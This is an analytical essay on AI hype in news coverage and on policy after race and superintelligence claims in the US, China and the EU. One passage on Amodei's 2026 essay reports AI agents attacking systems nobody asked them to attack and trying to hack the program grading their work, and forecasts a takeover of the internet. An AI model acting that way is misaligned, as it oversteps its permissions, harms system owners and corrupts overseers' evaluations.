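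They describe a similar loop for data centres. People fund data centres because they believe better AI needs ever more computing power, then treat the data centres as evidence that they were right. R1 seemed to need much less computing power, which might have broken this loop, but US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build quickly.

This account explains well why the race frame is so hard to dislodge. When DeepSeek succeeded, officials said the controls were leaking and should be tightened. If it had failed, they could still have argued for tighter controls by saying the existing ones were working, so the evidence had little bearing on their conclusion.

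Texts can document only part of the loop. They can show officials citing a data centre or an export control as evidence of a race, but not that the data centre would have gone unfunded without the race, because companies also build data centres for customers who pay for computing. Liu and Widder also go too far when they write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Two governments can really be competing over a chip even if people interpret the chip in four different ways. The Zhihu engineers who worried about CUDA seem to have been worried about that competition.

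### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Earlier publicity shaped how people interpreted DeepSeek's rise. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis traces how OpenAI's ChatGPT set off that publicity between November 2022 and August 2024. He analysed the metaphors, motifs and staging in the websites of six chatbots (including archived versions), public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles, and found four "building blocks".

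Bareis calls the first one *strategic ignorance*. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge when they were predicting likely sequences of words. OpenAI's landing page invited people to "Ask me anything", although the first version of ChatGPT did not look anything up and was trained on text collected in 2021.

The next block is *the weird and eerie*. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to convince him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Stories like this were alarming and made the technology seem powerful.

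*The battle* is the portrayal of competition between technology companies as a fight for survival. The newspaper favoured this portrayal more than the executives did. It ran a long article headlined "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever", while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". Pichai had reasons to sound responsible in an interview, but the finding still suggests that the press does not simply repeat what companies want.

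Bareis calls the last block *crossing the line of the normal*, meaning talk of apocalypse or salvation. In 2023 one open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and another compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman said the benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". Bareis thinks the warnings crowded out other problems, including misinformation and the concentration of data and models in a few companies.

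The study explains the storyline better than it explains ChatGPT's success. Bareis points out that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, got facts wrong and flopped. ChatGPT got facts wrong too, yet it had 100 million users by February 2023. He gives much of the credit to OpenAI's willingness to release the product early and to the way people first encountered it. But ChatGPT may also have been much more useful than BlenderBot, even though both made factual errors. Millions of people could find out what it did by trying it, without relying on news coverage.

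Bareis's searches of the New York Times returned 866 results, including some duplicates. He kept interviews with prominent figures and articles that focused on what chatbots could do. This selection is sensible for studying how hype works, but it makes the newspaper's coverage look more enthusiastic than a random sample would. His definition of hype adds to this effect because, unlike the neutral one, it requires the promise to be exaggerated and implausible.

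### Whom reporters quote

Most studies of AI news find that companies are the most prominent sources. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported in 2018 that a third of British articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. According to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

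In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to treat industry insiders simply as "experts" on what a system could do, while one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". It often presented people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they said.

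The media-monitoring firm Carma analyzed a much larger sample of 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that chief executives made up 43 percent of the leading groups of commentators. Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders, while Amodei, who had emphasized his company's caution, received 4 percent.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether sources affect the tone of coverage. The study covers 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables. The researchers tested a subset for agreement between coders and found it was high, with Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80, where 1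 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a business and 134 cited a researcher or other expert without company ties, but only 35 cited a politician or official and 8 cited an activist. Vicsek and colleagues counted the articles that cited each group, whereas Barakat counted the people quoted, which may be why these figures look more balanced than Barakat's. An article that quotes three executives and a professor would count once for each group in Vicsek and colleagues' study, but as three people from industry and one from outside it in Barakat's.

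Many of the academics quoted were describing systems they had built themselves, so Vicsek and colleagues also sorted the articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI being discussed.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
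| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are very large, but not all of them should be attributed to the sources. The study didn't randomly assign sources to stories, and a story's subject affects both its tone and the reporter's choice of sources. For example, a reporter covering a product launch will probably call the company and write something fairly positive, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer.

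Some journalists challenged the claims without quoting a critic. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38 percent still focused mostly on costs, compared with 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal. A close reading showed that the Times journalists were adding their own objections. Relying on company sources makes favourable coverage easier, but editors still have a good deal of choice.

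Officials were more critical of AI in these newspapers than the congressional speeches about beating China suggest. Of the 35 articles that cited a politician or official, 63 percent focused on AI's drawbacks and 14 percent on its benefits. The articles predate ChatGPT, so the politicians may have changed their minds since. They may also talk about AI's harms when a reporter asks about surveillance, and about leadership in AI when the subject is China.

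### Whether coverage is promotional or critical

Researchers disagree considerably about the overall tone of AI news. Vicsek and colleagues found that most of the 208 articles they studied contained neither grandiose promises nor complaints about broken ones, though complaints were more common than promises. Where hype appeared, it was often only a sentence or two connected to someone in the industry. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them. Only five articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses.

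Benefits outweighed costs overall, by 46 percent of articles to 37 percent. But the Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half the sample and was much more positive than the other two newspapers, in which costs led by 46 percent to 34 percent combined. Whether the American elite press appeared favourable to AI that year therefore depends on the Wall Street Journal's share of the sample.

There was also less coverage that year. In the same three newspapers, the number of articles about AI grew from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues count a period as hype only if coverage is both growing and enthusiastic, and they concluded that 2021–22 was a time of mild disillusionment. They do not claim that this lasted. Among the studies they review of the period after ChatGPT's release, two found more emphasis on risks and another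 found that positive coverage still dominated. Carma classed 57 percent of coverage in 2025 as positive and found that enthusiasm rose sharply around model launches, conferences and big investments, then fell.

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. A coder using the scheme of Vicsek and colleagues would probably classify Roose's conversation with Bing as an article about costs, since the chatbot behaved badly. Bareis considers it a prime example of hype because it made chatbots seem uncannily powerful. Vicsek and colleagues accept that their scheme leaves out "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe. This made little difference in 2021–22, when such predictions were rare, but the scheme would miss a lot of the coverage since 2023.

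Other critics are less concerned with tone than with what journalists take for granted. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) reviewed recent research in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* and argued that even when journalists' reports aren't favourable, they sustain hype by failing to report critically or find a wider range of sources. One study they drew on, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit complained that newspapers served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and gave too little space to people who wanted to resist it.

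A newspaper can publish plenty of criticism and still help the industry if every critic assumes that the technology is coming anyway. But expecting newspapers to challenge that assumption is a demanding standard. If AI was going to change society a great deal, a journalist who said so was reporting accurately, and giving equal space to people who denied it would have misled readers. The objection to calling AI inevitable is stronger when it concerns *how* AI will spread. Governments can decide whether schools or the police use a particular system, and an article that calls its adoption inevitable hides that decision.

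The pattern also appears in China. *Buzz Across Borders* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2025) used computational methods to examine four collections of news and social media posts, including about 30,000 Chinese news items. China led the world in online searches for "ChatGPT" even though few people there could easily use it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the study found that Chinese outlets amplified the global enthusiasm, often with sensational stories, and that commercially driven outlets relied repeatedly on technology companies and their executives. Because most Chinese readers couldn't test the product, the Chinese case is stronger evidence than the American one that coverage aroused the interest, though people may have searched for ChatGPT because friends abroad were using it.

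### Whether readers and officials believed it

Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely adopt a news frame wholesale, and that their education, values and experience of the subject affect how they interpret it. Carma compared coverage with audience responses and found that the media showed more trust in AI than audiences did in almost 70 percent of the markets surveyed, and overstated the intensity of people's anxiety in more than half of the countries. On what would make AI trustworthy, journalists wrote most about accuracy, while audiences put safety and the prevention of misuse first. Carma sells media analysis and its categories are broad, but these mismatches suggest that coverage does not determine opinion on its own.

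Officials and the press also influence each other. A minister may read about an AI race in a newspaper that got the story from the minister's press office. The most convincing textual evidence of influence is a copied distinctive phrase. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI", and Bareis traces her words to the open letter published a few months earlier. The warning had plainly reached her or her speechwriters. But the Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, two years before the letter, so she may have used the quotation to support regulation she already wanted.

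## Case studies of policy after claims of national AI leadership

As with von der Leyen's borrowed warning, it is useful to check what a government had already planned before attributing its policy to a claim of national leadership. In China, the United States and the European Union, older documents already contained a good part of the AI policy changes that followed a famous claim or shock and are often attributed to it.

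### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that ancient Chinese scholars had to master. More than 200 million people watched the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to catch up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030.

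Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into starting a space programme. He suggested that the matches influenced the plan's timing and ambition. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine treats this influence as the first step by which a board game set off the AI race between the United States and China.

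The link between AlphaGo's victories and China's 2017 AI plan rests mainly on the opinion of Kai-Fu Lee, published in 2018, after the plan was already famous. The match in Wuzhen can hardly have started work on the plan, since it took place only two months before the release, very little time to draft a national plan that runs to 2030. The match in Seoul, sixteen months before the release, is a more likely trigger.

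But the Chinese government had taken an interest in AI before either match. In July 2015 the State Council issued its "Internet Plus" guidelines, which listed AI among eleven priority areas. In May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost, four government agencies issued a three-year AI action plan, but they were carrying out the 2015 guidelines. The 2030 target for AI leadership also had a precedent. China had set the same date in 2014 for building a world-leading semiconductor industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

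Other governments may also have influenced the State Council. The Obama White House published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016, and Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017. Boine notes that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States. But its drafters wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, so they had foreign rivals in mind.

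AlphaGo may still have made the plan bigger or more urgent. Drafts from before and after March 2016 could settle this, but the Chinese government doesn't publish them. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, scholars have to infer Chinese leaders' intentions from public messages and successive versions of the rules. Any claim that AlphaGo influenced the plan is therefore a fairly weak inference.

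Even if Lee is right, the story is a poor example of hype changing policy. AlphaGo beat the best players in the world years before most experts expected it to, so an official who took AI more seriously afterwards was responding to a real advance. The Chinese government also did not try to excite the public. According to leaked instructions that Boine cites, it banned live coverage of the Wuzhen match, and some journalists were reportedly told not to mention Google.

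The Sputnik story is easier to document in Washington. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt. The commissioners wrote in their March 2021 final report that a computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. They recommended large subsidies for American chip factories. In 2022 Congress passed the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which included $52 billion in subsidies for the chip industry.

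Boine presents the act as carrying out the commission's recommendation. But Congress had authorised the subsidy programme in January 2021, two months before the final report, though it had not funded it. The commission had been sending Congress interim advice since 2019, so it may have influenced that vote too. By 2022 a worldwide chip shortage had also given lawmakers a reason to spend that was unrelated to Go. The commissioners used the story to argue for action, but we don't know whether it won any votes.

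Boine also finds an echo of China's plan in a leaked White House presentation. The presentation warned of Beijing "grabbing the commanding heights of the information domain", and the State Council had earlier written of occupying the commanding heights of AI. But the Americans may not have taken the phrase from the Chinese plan, since it goes back to Lenin and has been common in English for decades.

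### The AI Action Plan and the "wake-up call"

Bernama's *Trump Says Chinese AI App DeepSeek Should Be 'A Wakeup Call'* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Donald Trump returned to office the same day, and on 27 January he told House Republicans that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The Hill reported that he also thought it could be "very much a positive development", since companies might not need to spend so many billions.

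On 23 July 2025, the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan could easily be read as an attempt to beat China, prompted by fear after a Chinese success.

But Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before he spoke of a wake-up call. Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which took them 181. The order also removed policies left over from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and Government Technology reported that, before he took office, people had expected him to do so.

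R1 had been public for three days when Trump signed the order, so it could have influenced him. But Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune the following week, on 28 January, thought the administration had been as "blindsided" by DeepSeek as investors were. If so, R1 is unlikely to have shaped the order.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a similar account when the plan came out. In a statement released by the White House (2025), he called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" and said Trump had recognised this at the beginning of his administration. The dates support Rubio on the timing, though he had an obvious interest in making Trump look far-sighted.

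The administration kept to its original course on domestic AI rules after DeepSeek's breakthrough, which gave officials a vivid argument for what they already meant to do. Three days after Trump's remark, the law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that the breakthrough called into question the administration's inclination to leave AI alone. Lawmakers and companies were asking for tighter chip controls and clearer federal standards. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists accelerating innovation as the first of the plan's three pillars, ahead of infrastructure and international diplomacy and security.

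### Chip controls after DeepSeek

DeepSeek had more influence on the debate over export controls. On 16 April 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on China released a report on the company. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's announcement, described DeepSeek as a serious national security threat that secretly passed Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Mintz's summary, the committee recommended broader controls, more money for enforcement and rewards for people who report violations. The committee gave DeepSeek as its reason for these recommendations.

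It is less clear that DeepSeek influenced the officials who make the rules. The administration told Nvidia on 15 April that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter, according to Tech Policy Press. The committee's report came out a day later, so it can't have prompted that decision, but alarm about DeepSeek may have prompted both.

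The decision also continued a tightening of US chip controls on China that began in 2018. Nvidia introduced the H800 in response to the October 2022 controls. Officials restricted that chip too in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Requiring a licence for the H20 was the obvious next step, even without R1.

What followed was much less consistent. The decisions below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, and from the Commerce Department for 2026.

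| Date | Decision | Controls became |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Biden officials issue the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter |
| 15 April 2025 | Trump officials require a licence for H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump officials rescind the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Commerce approves H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government | Looser |
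| 13 January 2026 | Commerce agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce restricts chip sales to data centres abroad | Tighter |

Officials talked about beating China throughout this period, so that goal can't explain why they tightened export controls in some months and loosened them in others. They used it to defend both. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The House committee had argued for restricting chips to keep America ahead.

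Trade bargaining explains some of the changes better. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that US officials held back export controls during tariff talks with China. In July 2025 they dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnet exports to American firms.

The looser H200 policy had little effect at first. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) noted that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks thought China was rejecting the chip. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He seems to have wanted more exports, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say he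 pressed his staff in recent months to approve sales faster.

Then, on 16 November 2026, Commerce moved to tighten export controls instead. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule meant to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls by using data centres in other countries. The rule requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

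Commerce calls the products "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" in the text. The people who write export rules have clearly picked up the talk of superintelligence, but it probably didn't give them the idea for this rule. Biden's officials had already tried to close the same route through foreign data centres with the Diffusion Rule, in which they called the technology AI.

### The campaign against state AI laws

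Companies and politicians have also cited the race with China to argue for stopping American states from regulating AI. When the administration asked for advice on its Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about a patchwork of state laws. Google asked outright for *federal preemption*, meaning federal law would override state laws on the most advanced models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both submissions. The submissions show that companies made the race argument directly to the people writing the plan, which is evidence the Chinese case lacks.

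In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A central argument for the moratorium was that without it America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. Three weeks later the administration published its AI action plan under the title "Winning the Race".

Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, citing a race with adversaries for AI supremacy as part of his justification. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation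 is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By the end of November 2026, these efforts had not produced a federal statute.

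Colorado is the best candidate for a state that gave in to federal pressure. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may well have contributed, but Colorado was already backing away from the original law, more because of local businesses than because of China. Polis had voiced doubts about it on the day he signed it, and the legislature had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

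### Von der Leyen's forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had once thought. More than 200 scientists and scholars have since signed a letter asking her to retract such claims. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) make the case for the letter in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They think the Commission has adopted the views of American technology executives, whose claims are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives".

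Their main evidence that this affected policy is the AI Continent plan, the European Commission's programme for making Europe a leader in AI. The Commission wrote in the plan that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

The Commission published that plan on 9 April 2025, before von der Leyen's speech, so her statement can't have led to it. More probably, the speech and the plan both drew on expectations already common in the Commission. The expectation of AGI appears in an official document, which is evidence that the idea had reached policymakers. It is harder to say whether it changed their decisions, because Europe would need many more data centres for ordinary AI services even if AGI never arrived, and the Commission had other reasons to want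 them in Europe.

Shrishak and Birhane also try to estimate what the hype costs. The Commission's own generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years, and it relies on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The first figure is tiny for the Commission. The second covers years before von der Leyen's statement, and the Commission would have needed cloud computing anyway. Their objection to the Commission's "AI first" policy is stronger. The policy asks organisations to consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic decisions, which could lead them to use it where it doesn't help.

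The Commission has also moved to loosen its AI rules. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. On 19 November 2025 it proposed to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It justified the delay by saying that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

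The claim that Europe was falling behind probably contributed much more to this delay in European rules than the forecast of human-like reasoning did. Someone who really expected AI to reason like a person by 2026 would have a reason to hurry the rules along. The fear of falling behind was also older than the speech. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In February 2025 the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

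### Whether race talk makes regulation look like surrender

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* offers a general explanation for such retreats, a belief it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and can write the rules once it has an unassailable lead. Anyone who believes this will see a new safety requirement as helping a rival country. A choice between several reasonable policies then becomes a test of patriotism, and politicians who favour regulation have to defend themselves against the charge that they want their country to lose.

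The paper argues that this policy makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down enough to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of releasing powerful AI with little oversight.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and American firms attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. If that much investment couldn't preserve a lead for much more than a year, dropping a few safety rules is unlikely to do so.

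These figures probably exaggerate how fast the gap closed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test the paper also cites, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. By then the best models were near the highest score anyone could expect, so the leader had almost no room to pull away. Chatbot Arena scores may have a similar problem, because voters find it hard to rank two good answers to an everyday question. A country could be well ahead on difficult research tasks while the countries' scores on these benchmarks were nearly level.

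A lead of a few months might also be worth having. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS, whom the paper cites as opponents, argue that it is critical for AI breakthroughs to happen in the United States. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could grow instead of fading. According to the paper, the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but such benefits are doubtful. This is a forecast about technology nobody has built, and the convergence of chatbots in 2024 can't show whether it is correct.

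People who take the rivalry seriously also have evidence beyond rhetoric. Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to charges over selling its tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that was on an American blacklist for supporting supercomputing linked to nuclear activities. Cadence paid about $213 million in penalties. Chinese leaders talk about AI competitively too. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips.

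All this is a good reason to guard American technology, but not to stop regulating American companies. Someone can think the rivalry is real and still want the government to test powerful models before anyone uses them. Anthropic took roughly this position in its advice on the Action Plan, supporting American dominance in AI while also asking for federal agencies that could "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

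The paper's title is too broad for what has happened in Washington, because talk of an AI race helped to justify very strict regulation in the form of chip controls, which cost Nvidia billions. Politicians who talk about the race tend to oppose rules that slow down American developers and support rules that slow down Chinese ones. This bias is still serious, because most of the people an unsafe American model could harm first are Americans.

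China's rules on generative AI are harder to square with the theory that race thinking leads to deregulation. A 2023 draft would have required companies to get approval before releasing generative AI products. The final version, published that July, dropped blanket licensing, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes this change as a sign of race thinking in Beijing. But regulators kept the security assessments, the duty to register algorithms and the requirement to follow "core socialist values", evidently because Chinese leaders cared more about political control than about moving a few months faster. China, supposedly the reckless rival, therefore had national rules for chatbots while the United States had no comparable federal law.

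Six months after Trump's order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that American states, too, were increasingly regulating AI. They were passing or considering rules on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. The bills were narrower than earlier ones, some of which governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed as too hard on the industry. Concern for the industry seems to have weakened these laws, but that concern may have been more about local jobs and investment than about China.

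Congress moved more slowly. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal AI law that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

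Democrats won the House in November. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. The president could still veto such a law, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, expects that threat to keep new rules light. The election is a more likely reason for Trahan's change of wording than anything that happened in China between June and November.

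## Case studies of policy after warnings about superintelligence

While politicians who talk about an AI race usually want their own country to go faster, people who warn about superintelligence usually want everyone to slow down, which no government can arrange alone. Governments have nonetheless held summits, founded institutes and passed a few laws after prominent warnings, though some of this work was already in progress before the warnings.

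### The 2023 statements and Bletchley Park

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier. No leading laboratory stopped. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

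Eight days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, the week before the summit, he quoted the extinction statement and announced an AI safety institute that would examine new models.

But the British government had announced a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots in mid-March, before either statement, and in April it gave the taskforce £100 million. The institute grew out of that taskforce. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before their statement came out. He could then cite hundreds of experts for a worry that a few executives had already raised with him. The statement may have made the summit more ambitious, but the institute's money and staff came from the earlier plan.

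At the Bletchley Park summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limits on those models. Sunak had said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and the institute needed the companies' cooperation to test models before release.

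### Amodei's essay

By 2026 many of the warnings came from inside AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, and thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

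Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. They did little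 damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Outsiders could check some of these reasons more easily than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, so nobody had to take Amodei's word that it happened. Readers had to rely much more on the companies for evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, and the forecast about a future swarm was Amodei's opinion.

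His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.
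3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose that anyone stop training models. He thought a slowdown had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

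Anthropic had volunteered for the step that required the least sacrifice and made the larger sacrifices depend on other people. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected that the evaluators would have no power to punish anyone. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, went further and suggested that failure was built into the plan.

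But a sincere person might have made the same conditional offer. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it, and companies that worried less about the danger might build equally dangerous models. We therefore can't infer much about Amodei's motives from his conditions. We would learn more if Anthropic refused to slow down after its rivals and the government had agreed to.

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) quotes him agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, a commitment that people could later check. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis was more cautious in his support, according to Goertzel.

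### Trump's "hoax" call

On 14 September, President Donald Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speaker. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, quotes Trump as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Trump added that the push to slow AI was helping people who didn't want it to succeed, who might be "political people", and that "it could also be China".

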